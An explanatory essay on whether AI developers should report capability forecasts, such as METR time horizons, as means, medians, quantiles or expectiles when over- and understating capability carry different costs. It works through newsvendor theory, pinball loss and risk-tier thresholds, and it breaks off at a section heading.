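# Quantile or mean: what AI developers should report when over- and understating capability cost different amounts

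## Capability reports and point forecasts

Companies that build advanced AI models publish estimates of what their current and future models can do and how dangerous they are. Customers, regulators and the companies' own safety staff use these estimates to decide how much to rely on a model and how closely to guard it. Most of these estimates are uncertain, and the publisher has to decide how to reflect that uncertainty in a figure. For example, a developer that believes its next model will probably handle tasks that take a skilled person about ten hours, but might handle tasks that take thirty, has to decide which number to publish.

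The developer has a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every length of task the model might turn out to manage. A point forecast is a single figure that the developer reports in place of that distribution. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that forecasts should be distributions, but grants that many practical situations require a single figure because of decision-making, reporting requirements or tradition.

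A developer might think its model's limit is as likely to fall below ten hours as above, with one chance in ten that it exceeds thirty. The quantile at level 0.9 is the value that the limit falls at or below with probability 0.9, here thirty hours. The median is the quantile at level 0.5, here ten hours. The mean is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability. If the probabilities follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on the scale of ratios, a limit below a third of the median is as likely as one above three times the median, and the mean is a little over fourteen hours. The mean is higher than the median because a limit of forty hours would be thirty hours above the median, while no limit can be more than ten hours below it.

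So ten, fourteen and thirty hours all summarise one belief, and the developer could honestly publish any of them. A reader who sees only the number can't tell which summary it is. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who noticed the same problem in economic forecasting. They point out that people asked for their "best prediction", without being told what "best" means, may give a mean, a median, a mode (the single most likely value) or, if they fear one direction of error more than the other, some other quantile. Gneiting's remedy is to tell forecasters beforehand either how their errors will be penalised or which feature of the distribution to report.

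### What a time horizon measures

Whether a model can "handle" a task, as in the example, also depends on a percentage, the success rate required. The usual measure of the length of task a model can manage is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to try them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the model on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in skilled-human time, at which the curve gives the model a 50%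 chance of success.

The hours therefore describe how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works. A model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Long horizons are hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above sixteen hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

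The 50% in "50% time horizon" is the model's success rate on tasks of that length. It is easily mistaken for METR's confidence in the estimate, partly because people also express confidence in percentages. In the running example, the developer is uncertain about the next model's 50% time horizon, and the percentages that describe this uncertainty are separate from the success rate. An 80% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five, is shorter than the 50% time horizon because models do better on easier tasks. But the 0.8 quantile of the developer's predictive distribution, about 21 hours, is longer than the median. A developer that wanted to publish a cautiously high figure and confused the two would publish a lower one.

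A model's 50% success rate at its time horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore reflects both variation between tasks and luck on a single attempt. Uncertainty about where the horizon lies is separate, and METR reports it as an interval. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, for instance, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

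Any rule that penalises errors by the hour, as the proposal below does, assumes that an hour is a sensible unit of error. That assumption may not hold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. The fitted difficulty barely changed between about two and thirty minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

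### Measured capability, forecasts and probabilities of harm

The running example concerns a model that does not exist yet, but developers also publish test results for existing models and judgements about how likely their models are to cause serious harm. The theory of point forecasts applies differently to these reports.

A capability measurement describes a finished model, and it is uncertain because the test is limited. For example, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. This estimate applies to AISI's own testing setup, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task, and only to tasks that resemble those in its test suite. No later event reveals the true value. A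 bigger or better test reduces the uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it.

A forecast can eventually be compared with what happens. A developer may forecast how capable its next model will be or when models will reach a given level. METR did the latter when it extended its trend line and arrived at 2030 for a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. The direction of error reverses for dates, because a date that is too late understates the pace of progress. A forecaster who fears understatement would therefore choose an early date, which is a low quantile of the arrival time. The choice between mean, median and quantile matters just as much here. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026), a paper on forecasts of how long something will take to happen, treats the mean, the median and the 90th percentile as different reports and pairs each with its own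 scoring rule. If there is any chance that the capability never arrives, the mean waiting time is infinite, but the median stays finite as long as that chance is below one half.

Developers report probabilities of harm in a newer type of document, usually in words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issues a system card with each model that assesses its dangerous and useful capabilities. Every three to six months it also issues a Risk Report, which judges the overall level of risk with safeguards in place. In the first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. In the second report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026),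 the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Even if the company had written 1% instead of "low", the case would differ from the ten-hour model. With that model, the developer is uncertain about a number of hours, and a quantile is one number from the range of possible values. Harm either happens or does not, and the 1% would already be the developer's probability of harm.

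### Errors in two directions

How much a wrong number matters depends on how people use it, and the decisions with the highest stakes involve risk tiers. A risk tier is a defined level of dangerous capability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy with such tiers, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also has developers assess risks against tiers set in advance, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such thresholds as early warnings or red lines.

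Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows what a tier looks like in practice. One threshold covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these systems, the company plans filters on what the model will answer, access controls for trusted users who need exemptions, and security measures. Another threshold covers AI that automates research. Anthropic will treat it as met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, so either a measurement or a forecast can trigger it.

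These tiers describe what a model lets people do, so a developer has to judge which description a test score matches. But suppose, for illustration, that a tier begins at a 50% time horizon of twenty hours. The developer in the example gives its model about a one in five chance of reaching it. With the same model and the same beliefs, reporting the median would put the model well below the tier, while reporting the 0.9 quantile would put it well above and trigger the stronger safeguards.

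Understating capability leaves safeguards too weak for the model, or leads the developer to start building them too late. A common cause is under-elicitation, where testing fails to bring out all that a model can do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly two hours to fourteen. AISI had kept the lower limit to make results comparable over time and had said openly that it understated what models could do, but anyone who took the two-hour figure as a ceiling would still have been wrong by a factor of seven.

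Developers know about this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to test in ways that "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The assessment gave that part of the framework only half marks, because the company offered no evidence that its testers would try as hard as a real attacker.

A developer that overstates a model's capability may also cause harm by placing it in too high a tier, then holding back a useful product or blocking legitimate users with unnecessary filters. Customers may hand over work that the model then gets wrong. METR warns that a 50% time horizon of some number of hours does not mean every shorter task can be delegated, since some work is worth automating only when the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons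 that analysts infer from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use on their own research. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap is partly due to tasks inside a company being messier than test tasks, so it does not show that the benchmarks measured their own tasks wrongly. But a customer who expected the benchmark-based horizons to hold for messy work would still be badly misled.

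One published number can therefore be too low for an attacker who spends heavily on computing power and too high for an office that wants to hand its projects over to the AI. The two mistakes may also do different amounts of harm. If a missed weapons capability could contribute to a catastrophe, while an unnecessary filter mostly annoys users and loses sales, the developer has a reason to report a higher figure, though how much higher is less obvious.

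The proposal to be tested uses the cost ratio, which is the cost of understating capability by one unit divided by the cost of overstating it by one unit. The developer reports the cost-matched quantile, whose level is the cost of understatement divided by the sum of the two costs. If the cost ratio is 1, the level is 0.5 and the developer in the example publishes ten hours. If the ratio is 9, the level is 0.9 and it publishes thirty hours. The developer could instead publish the mean, a little over fourteen hours, whatever the two costs are, or publish the whole predictive distribution and let each reader choose a figure that suits their own costs.

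## Why the cheapest point forecast is a quantile

The idea of matching a quantile to two costs comes from inventory management, where a shopkeeper has to order stock before knowing how much will sell. The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Newsvendor Inventory Problem* give the example of a gift shop that orders dated silver ornaments in July to sell at Christmas. Each ornament costs $55 and sells for $80, and the shop sells any leftovers in January for $40 each. Ordering one too few therefore loses $25 of profit, and ordering one too many loses $15. The owner expects demand for five, six, seven or eight ornaments, with probabilities of 20%, 25%, 30% and 25%.

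The owner can decide whether to order each ornament in turn. The seventh will sell at full price if at least seven customers want one, and the probability of that is 55%. Its expected gain is $13.75 (55% of $25) and its expected loss is $6.75 (45% of $15), so it is worth ordering. The eighth has a 25% chance of selling at full price. Its expected gain is $6.25 and its expected loss is $11.25, so the owner should stop at seven. The total expected profit is $142 for six ornaments, $149 for seven and $144 for eight.

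The owner can get the same answer by increasing the order until the probability that demand won't exceed it is at least 25 / (25 + 15), or 0.625. That probability is 0.45 for six ornaments and 0.75 for seven, so the order should be seven. The calculation doesn't use average demand, which is 6.6.

### Raising the figure hour by hour

An AI developer choosing a point forecast can reason the same way, with hours in place of ornaments. Let c_u be the harm from understating the next model's 50% time horizon by one hour, and c_o the harm from overstating it by one hour. Suppose c_u is 9 and c_o is 1, in whatever unit the developer uses to measure harm.

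Suppose the developer's belief about the horizon is still lognormal with a median of 10 hours, and has a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logarithms. The developer then sees about a two-in-three chance that the horizon is between 4.5 and 22 hours, which is within a factor of 2.2 of the median. The 0.9 quantile is now 27.9 hours instead of 30, and the mean is 13.8 hours.

Suppose the developer starts at ten hours and considers raising the figure slightly. If the true horizon is higher than the figure, the increase reduces the understatement and saves 9 per hour. If the true horizon is lower, the increase adds to the overstatement and costs 1 per hour. At ten hours the two cases are equally likely, so the expected saving is 4.5 per hour and the expected cost is 0.5. At 13.8 hours the chance that the horizon is higher has fallen to 34%, but the expected saving, 3.1, is still well above the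 expected cost, 0.66. At 27.9 hours the chance is 10% and the expected saving and cost are both 0.9, so the developer should stop there. At forty hours a further increase would have an expected saving of 0.37 and an expected cost of 0.96, so a developer at that figure should lower it.

If τ is the probability that the horizon falls at or below the reported figure, the stopping point is where c_u (1 − τ) equals c_o τ. Rearranging gives

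τ = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

Anyone who picks a quantile level therefore also picks a cost ratio, perhaps without meaning to. Arrow, Harris and Marschak made this point in *Optimal Inventory Policy* (1951) about earlier writers, who had started from an acceptable probability of running out of stock. That probability depended on an unstated judgement of how much damage a shortage would do. Arrow and colleagues stated the judgement openly and weighed the cost of extra stock against its expected benefit. Similarly, a developer that reports the 0.95 quantile out of habit is acting as if understatement were nineteen times as costly as overstatement.

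### Differentiating the expected cost

The result also follows from a little calculus. The penalty in the example is pinball loss, which grows in a straight line on each side of the truth, with a different slope on each side. If the developer reports a and the horizon turns out to be Y, the cost is c_u (Y − a) when Y is higher than a, and c_o (a − Y) when it is not. Writing E for an average over the predictive distribution, the expected cost of reporting a is

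C(a) = c_u E[max(Y − a, 0)] + c_o E[max(a − Y, 0)]

Let F(a) be the probability that Y is at or below a. Raising a slightly shrinks the understatement with probability 1 − F(a) and enlarges the overstatement with probability F(a), so the slope of the expected cost is

C′(a) = −c_u (1 − F(a)) + c_o F(a)

Setting the slope to zero gives F(a) = c_u / (c_u + c_o), the same level as before. F never falls as a rises, so the slope never falls either, and this point is a minimum. Multiplying both costs by the same number leaves the answer unchanged, so the developer needs only their ratio, not the absolute size of either harm.

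*Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) gives the same derivation and traces the idea back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1888. Edgeworth was working out how much cash a bank should hold to cover withdrawals, which is a form of the newsvendor problem.

Forecasters can use pinball loss to estimate a quantile from past cases, as well as to pick one from a distribution they already have. Statisticians had long estimated medians by fitting lines that minimise the sum of absolute errors. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) generalised this method by giving errors above and below the line different weights. If errors above the line count nine times as much as errors below it, roughly 90% of the observations end up below the line.

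### What reporting the mean would cost

The table compares five figures the developer might publish, still assuming that understatement costs nine times as much as overstatement.

| Reported figure (hours) | Expected understatement (hours) | Expected overstatement (hours) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (median) | 5.85 | 2.08 | 54.8 |
| 13.8 (mean) | 4.28 | 4.28 | 42.8 |
| 20 | 2.66 | 8.89 | 32.8 |
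| 27.9 (0.9 quantile) | 1.55 | 15.66 | 29.6 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 26.98 | 33.8 |

Reporting the mean gives an expected loss about 45% higher than reporting the 0.9 quantile, and reporting the median gives one 85% higher. The 0.9 quantile minimizes expected loss even though it will usually be too high and its expected overstatement is ten times its expected understatement.

If overstating the horizon by an hour is as bad as understating it by an hour, the median is a better forecast than the mean, with an expected absolute error of 7.9 hours instead of 8.6. The horizon is more likely to be below the mean than above it, so lowering the forecast from the mean reduces the error more often than it increases it. The mean can look neutral because its expected overstatement and understatement are equal, at 4.28 hours each.

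In this distribution, the probability of a horizon at or below the mean is 0.66, so the mean is the 0.66 quantile. It has the lowest expected cost only for someone with a cost ratio of about 1.9. The mean's quantile level also depends on the developer's uncertainty. With the same median and a log standard deviation of 0.2, the mean would be the 0.54 quantile, which suits a cost ratio of about 1.2. With a log standard deviation of 1.2, it would be the 0.73 quantile, which suits a ratio of about 2.6. A developer that always publishes its mean is therefore in effect changing its cost ratio whenever its uncertainty changes. The mean is justified if costs grow with the square of the error, as *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting* (Lee, 2007) shows alongside the derivation for pinball loss.

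The developer doesn't need a precise cost ratio to get most of the benefit. Twenty hours would be the best figure at a ratio of about 4, and forty hours at a ratio of about 23. If the true ratio is 9, publishing either figure raises the expected cost by less than 15%. Treating equal costs as unequal raises it more. If the true ratio is 1, publishing 27.9 hours has an expected cost of 17.2, more than twice that of publishing the median.

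The slope of the expected cost depends on how likely the horizon is to exceed the reported figure, but not by how much. Suppose the developer learns that any horizon above 27.9 hours would exceed that figure by twice as much as previously thought. The mean rises from 13.8 to 15.3 hours, and the expected cost of reporting 27.9 rises from 29.6 to 43.6. Yet 27.9 is still the best figure, because reporting one more hour saves 9 whether the horizon is 30 hours or 300. Koenker counts this insensitivity as a strength, since a few odd observations can't distort a quantile the way they distort a mean, but it is less welcome if those observations are the ones the developer fears most.

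### Why a fixed correction fails

The 0.9 quantile in the example is 14.1 hours above the mean. That gap is specific to the example, so adding 14.1 hours to every average forecast would not generally give the 0.9 quantile.

The economist Clive Granger proposed a correction of this kind in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969 and reprinted as Granger (2001). He argued that squared costs are unrealistic in economics and management, and suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast, an approach he called "useful, although suboptimal".

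Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, explain when a constant is good enough. Granger had studied processes that follow a normal distribution, the ordinary bell curve, in which forecasts are always equally uncertain. If the uncertainty changes over time, the best correction changes with it. For a normal distribution and pinball loss, the best figure is

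mean + z × standard deviation

where z is the quantile at level τ of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a cost ratio of 9, z is 1.28. Doubling the standard deviation doubles the correction, while a much larger cost ratio moves the figure surprisingly little. A table in Cain and Janssen (1995), in *Real Estate Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, puts z at about 1.34 for a ratio of 10 and 2.33 for a ratio of 100.

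The correction to the mean can also be negative. Cain and Janssen asked an estate agent what mistakes in valuing a house would cost, and fitted straight lines to the answers. Overvaluing was about one and a half times as costly as undervaluing, so the agent's best figure was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean. With the typical errors of their price model, this lowered the valuation by about $2,000 on houses that sold for an average of $110,000.

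The next table keeps the AI developer's median at ten hours and varies the uncertainty. The uncertainty might be low for a model that is nearly finished and high for one that is years away.

| Log standard deviation | Mean (hours) | 0.9 quantile (hours) | Mean plus 14.1 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.2 | 12.9 | 24.3 |
| 0.4 | 10.8 | 16.7 | 24.9 |
| 0.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| 1.2 | 20.5 | 46.5 | 34.7 |

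The fixed correction is far too large when the developer is fairly sure and too small when it is very unsure. In the top row, the expected cost is 14.1 with the correction, 8.1 for the plain mean and 4.1 for the 0.9 quantile, so the correction is worse than none. Christoffersen and Diebold also found that when uncertainty is low enough, the plain mean beats a mean with a correction sized for average conditions.

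Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, shows that adding a fixed number of standard deviations to the mean works when the distribution keeps its shape and only shifts or stretches. A lognormal distribution keeps its shape in logarithms but not in hours, so the rule fails here if it is applied in hours. A developer that added 1.28 standard deviations in hours to the mean in the bottom row would report about 68 hours instead of 46.5. The correct calculation adds the 1.28 standard deviations in logarithms and then converts back to hours, which is the same as multiplying the median by e raised to the power of 1.28 times the log standard deviation.

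When a lognormal distribution is extremely wide, with a log standard deviation above about 2.56, a small chance of enormous values pulls the mean above the 0.9 quantile. A developer with a cost ratio of 9 should then report less than its mean, so reporting something above the mean is not a safe substitute for calculating the quantile.

Choosing the best figure also leaves much of the expected cost in place. At a log standard deviation of 0.8, the best figure still has an expected cost of 29.6, while at 0.2 even the uncorrected mean has an expected cost of only 8.1. If better tests could narrow the developer's uncertainty that much, they would reduce the expected cost more than any improvement in how the developer summarises its current beliefs.

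### What the derivation assumes

The result depends on four assumptions, all of which the gift shop meets more easily than an AI developer does.

- Costs rise in a straight line. The fortieth hour of understatement has to cost as much as the first. Arrow and colleagues also considered a fixed penalty for any shortage, however small, and with that penalty the two unit costs no longer settle the answer by themselves. Straight lines are sufficient but not strictly necessary, since Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, identifies a wider class of cost functions that lead to quantiles.

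- The cost ratio is known. Porteus (2008), in *The Newsvendor Problem*, makes this part of the definition of the problem. The shop can read its costs off its price list. Arrow and colleagues warned that organisations with aims other than profit can estimate such costs only roughly.

- The predictive distribution is known. The shop's 0.625 applies to the true probabilities of demand. A developer has only its own estimate of F, and if that estimate is too narrow, its 0.9 quantile will be too low.

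- One decision-maker bears both costs. The shop's owner loses the $25 or the $15 personally. A developer that overstates capability may lose sales, while the harm from understating it may fall on the public. Readers of the published figure can also have different costs from one another, in which case no single figure is cheapest for all of them.

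## Which cost functions lead to a quantile

A developer's costs may not rise in a straight line with each hour of error. Mistaking a two-hour horizon for a four-hour one could matter as much as mistaking a fifty-hour horizon for a hundred-hour one, although the second error is 25 times as many hours. Gneiting allows for this by measuring the error after converting hours to another scale. Let g be any function that never falls as hours rise. If the developer reports a and the horizon turns out to be Y, the cost is

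c_u (g(Y) − g(a)) when Y is above a

c_o (g(a) − g(Y)) when Y is at or below a

Gneiting calls cost functions of this kind generalised piecewise linear. If g leaves the hours unchanged, the cost function is pinball loss. If g is the logarithm, every doubling of the hours counts the same.

The best figure is still the quantile at level c_u / (c_u + c_o) for any g. On the new scale the cost is ordinary pinball loss, so the best figure is the quantile of g(Y) at this level. Rescaling keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the horizon with 90% of the probability at or below it is the same before and after.

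Gneiting's *Mean, Median, Mode, More or Quantiles as Optimal Point Predictors* gives the example of a wind farm that has to forecast wind speed. The farm's output rises with the cube of the speed until the turbines reach their limit. If the forecast is too low, the farm sells its surplus power at a loss, and if it is too high, the farm buys the missing power on the spot market. These costs are linear in power but curve steeply in wind speed, and the best forecast of wind speed is still a quantile.

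### Why no other costs will do

Conversely, if a cost function makes the quantile at a given level the best figure to report for every predictive distribution, the function must be generalised piecewise linear. Gneiting credits this result to Thomson and Saerens. It requires some mild conditions, chiefly that the cost is zero when the report equals the truth and changes smoothly with the report everywhere else.

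To see why, suppose the horizon is five hours with probability 0.9 and fifty hours with probability 0.1. Every figure between five and fifty is then a 0.9 quantile, so all of them must have the same expected cost. Raising the figure from 20 to 21 must therefore save nine times as much when the truth is fifty as it adds when the truth is five. The same holds if the higher outcome is 500 hours, so the saving can't depend on how far above 21 the truth lies.

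This makes the straight-line assumption more precise. The step from 20 to 21 hours may change the cost by more or less than the step from 100 to 101, and g captures such differences. But the step from 20 to 21 has to change the cost by the same amount whether the model turns out to manage 22 hours or 2,000.

A cost function outside this family can still make a certain quantile the best report for one particular distribution, as squared error does with the 0.66 quantile in the running example.

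The same g must also apply to both kinds of error. If harm from understatement grows with each hour but harm from overstatement grows with each doubling, an extra hour of overstatement adds less harm at high figures than at low ones. The best quantile level then depends on the figure itself, so a fixed ratio can't determine it.

### Capability has no natural unit

Unlike wind speed, capability has no agreed unit. Fithian's finding that difficulty barely changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks is a reason to doubt that either hours or log hours measure capability evenly. A developer could reasonably average its beliefs in hours, in log hours or in points on some benchmark. The table shows the results for the running example when the developer averages on one scale and then converts back to hours.

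| Scale | Mean, converted back to hours | 0.9 quantile, converted back to hours |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of hours | 10.0 | 27.9 |
| Square root of hours | 11.7 | 27.9 |
| Hours | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Square of hours | 19.0 | 27.9 |

Two analysts with identical beliefs could therefore publish means that differ by almost a factor of two just because they chose different units, while their quantiles would still describe the same model. This is probably the best argument for quantiles that doesn't rely on unequal costs, and it applies equally to the median and the 0.9 quantile.

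The argument applies only to scales that rank models in the same order. If a coding benchmark and a biology benchmark rank two models differently, no rescaling can turn one benchmark's scores into the other's. The problem is milder when many models get a perfect score on a benchmark. If the 0.9 quantile is a perfect score, it is still correct in points, but nobody can convert it back to hours.

### Costs that lead to other figures

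Squared error, (Y − a)², leads to the mean, but so do some other costs. Gneiting cites a theorem by Savage, under similar conditions, that the mean is best for every distribution exactly when the cost has the form

φ(Y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(Y − a)

where φ is a convex function (one that curves upwards) and φ′ is its slope. Squared error is the case φ(Y) = Y². With any cost in this family, the benefit of raising the figure by a small amount is proportional to how far the truth lies above it. With generalised piecewise linear costs, the benefit is the same at any distance.

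Some costs in Savage's family penalise understatement more heavily than overstatement. One of them, which economists use to judge forecasts of market volatility, is

Y/a − ln(Y/a) − 1

On this measure, reporting a tenth of the true horizon costs 6.7 and reporting ten times the true horizon costs 1.4, yet the mean is still the best figure to report. So a developer that wants to reject the mean has to argue both that understatement is worse and that its costs are closer to the generalised piecewise linear kind.

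A developer might instead square the errors and weight the two sides differently, with c_u (Y − a)² for understatement and c_o (a − Y)² for overstatement. The best figure is then an expectile, which is the value of a that satisfies

c_u E[max(Y − a, 0)] = c_o E[max(a − Y, 0)]

An expectile balances the expected sizes of the two errors, whereas a quantile balances their probabilities. With equal weights, the expectile is the mean. With weights of 9 to 1, it is the value at which the expected overstatement is nine times the expected understatement, about 27 hours in the running example. This is close to the 0.9 quantile only by coincidence. If the log standard deviation were 1.2, the expectile would be about 54 hours and the quantile 46.5.

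Unlike quantiles, expectiles depend on how extreme outcomes are. If every horizon above 27.9 hours were twice as far above that figure, the expectile would rise from 27 to about 35 hours.

Gneiting notes that businesses often judge forecasts by the absolute percentage error, |Y − a| / Y, and warns that this measure encourages severe underforecasts. An underestimate can't be wrong by more than 100%, but an overestimate can be wrong by any percentage. In the running example, the best figure under this measure would be 5.3 hours, about half the median. Ranking developers by average percentage error would therefore reward them for understating capability.

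The steepest of the common alternatives is LINEX cost, which Christoffersen and Diebold trace to Varian's work on property valuation in 1974. Up to a constant multiple, it is

exp(k(Y − a)) − k(Y − a) − 1

When k is positive, the cost rises exponentially with understatement and roughly in a straight line with overstatement. Setting the slope of the expected cost to zero gives

a = (1/k) ln E[exp(kY)]

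For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the report that minimizes expected LINEX cost is μ + kσ²/2. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the correction to the mean, whereas with pinball loss the correction doubles. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) uses LINEX cost to produce deliberately high forecasts of how far a river will rise, because recovering from a flood can cost much more than preparing for one.

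LINEX cost gives no usable answer in the running example. The probabilities in a lognormal distribution shrink too slowly at high values to offset an exponential cost, so the average of exp(kY) is infinite for every positive k. Reporting three hours and reporting three hundred both have an infinite expected cost, so the developer can't use expected cost to choose between them. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) deals with the same average, which is the basis of a measure called entropic risk, and covers only distributions for which the average is finite.

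A developer could avoid the infinity by applying LINEX cost to log hours. The best figure is then the median multiplied by exp(kσ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of log hours. At k = 1 the cost becomes the volatility measure above, and the best figure is the mean, 13.8 hours. A developer could also cap the harm, since no real harm grows exponentially forever, but the best figure might then depend mostly on the cap it chose.

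*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021) describes a cost function that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology adopted it for daily maximum temperatures, after anecdotal evidence that the public tolerates errors of about 1°C and finds an error of 9°C little worse than one of 8°C. If overstatement and understatement are weighted differently, the best figure to report is a compromise between a quantile and an expectile. It approaches the quantile as the range of errors treated as small shrinks, and the expectile as that range grows.

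The next table gives the best figure in the running example for each of these costs.

| Cost | Best figure | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, understatement weighted 9 to 1 | 0.9 quantile | 27.9 |
| Squared error | Mean | 13.8 |
| Squared error, understatement weighted 9 to 1 | 0.9 expectile | 27 |
| Absolute percentage error | Median after weighting each outcome by 1/Y | 5.3 |
| LINEX in hours, exponential for understatement | None | – |

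### Crossing a risk tier

Some of the developer's most important costs jump at a threshold instead of rising gradually with the size of the error. When a capability estimate determines a model's risk tier, an error matters only if it puts the model in the wrong tier.

Let C_m be the cost of missing a crossing, which means leaving safeguards weak on a model that is above the tier. Let C_f be the cost of a false alarm, which means strengthening them on a model that is below it. Let p be the probability that the model is above the tier. Withholding the safeguards has an expected cost of p C_m, and applying them has an expected cost of (1 − p) C_f. Applying them is cheaper when

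p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act on any probability above 10%.

The developer can reach the same decision by looking at a quantile. The probability that the model is at or below the tier is 1 − p, so the condition is the same as

1 − p < C_m / (C_m + C_f)

If the probability that the capability is at or below the tier is less than some level, the quantile at that level is above the tier. The developer should therefore apply the safeguards when the quantile at level C_m / (C_m + C_f) is above the tier. This level has the same form as the level of the cost-matched quantile, but it uses the costs of the two wrong decisions instead of the costs per hour.

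Suppose again that the tier begins at twenty hours. In the running example, the model has a 19% chance of exceeding it. If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, withholding the safeguards has an expected cost of 1.74 false alarms and applying them has an expected cost of 0.81. The 0.9 quantile, 27.9 hours, is above the tier and leads to the right decision, while the mean and the median are below it and lead to the wrong one. If a miss is only three times as costly, the developer should apply the safeguards only when the chance of exceeding the tier is above 25%, so it should not apply them here. The matching 0.75 quantile, 17.2 hours, is below the tier.

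Weather services use the same rule. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) considers people deciding whether to protect themselves against rain. Someone whose protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents should act whenever the 90% quantile of the rainfall forecast is above zero.

The step at a tier fits Gneiting's theorem, because g can be a function that is 0 up to the tier and 1 above it. This g is constant on each side of the tier, so the matching quantile is a best figure, but others are equally good. For example, a report of 21 hours would trigger the same safeguards as a report of 27.9. Arrow and colleagues considered a different case, a fixed penalty for any shortage, in which the step moves with the shop's order, whereas the tier does not depend on what the developer reports.

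### One figure for several tiers

A developer usually has more than one tier, and a single quantile can serve all of them if they share a cost ratio. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) shows this for weather warnings. In its example, a marine service issues warnings for strong winds, gales and storms, which begin at 25, 34 and 48 knots. At every tier, misses and false alarms have costs in the proportion 0.7 to 0.3, so the forecaster finds the 0.7 quantile of wind speed and issues whichever warning covers it.

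In the same example, mistakes about the storm threshold matter twice as much as mistakes about the other two. This doesn't change the right warning, because it doubles the cost of both misses and false alarms. Similarly, an AI developer has reason to report a higher quantile for a higher tier only if misses become more costly relative to false alarms, not just because more is at stake.

The right quantile may well depend on how severe the outcome is. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes a flood warning service for a fictitious town, which should issue a warning when the probability of a flood reaches 50% for the lowest category, 25% for the next and 20% for the most extreme. The matching quantiles are at levels 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8, so no single quantile is right for all three categories.

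No other single figure is guaranteed to work either. Suppose a developer has one tier at twenty hours, where a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, and another at forty hours, where a miss costs 49 times as much and different safeguards apply. The developer should act only on the second tier, because the 4% chance of crossing it is above the required 2%, while the 19% chance of crossing the first is below the required 25%. To lead to both decisions, a single number would have to be at most twenty and also more than forty, which is impossible. The developer would have to publish two quantiles, or the probability of crossing each tier.

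The cost of a missed crossing may also depend on how far the model is past the tier. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) analyses an investor who pays a fixed price for an uncertain return, so the profit or loss depends on the gap between them. The investor should buy when an expectile of the return exceeds the price. By analogy, if a model ten hours past the tier does ten times as much harm as a model one hour past it, and the cost of a false alarm scales the same way, the developer should compare the tier with an expectile.

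### Pinball loss as a sum over possible tiers

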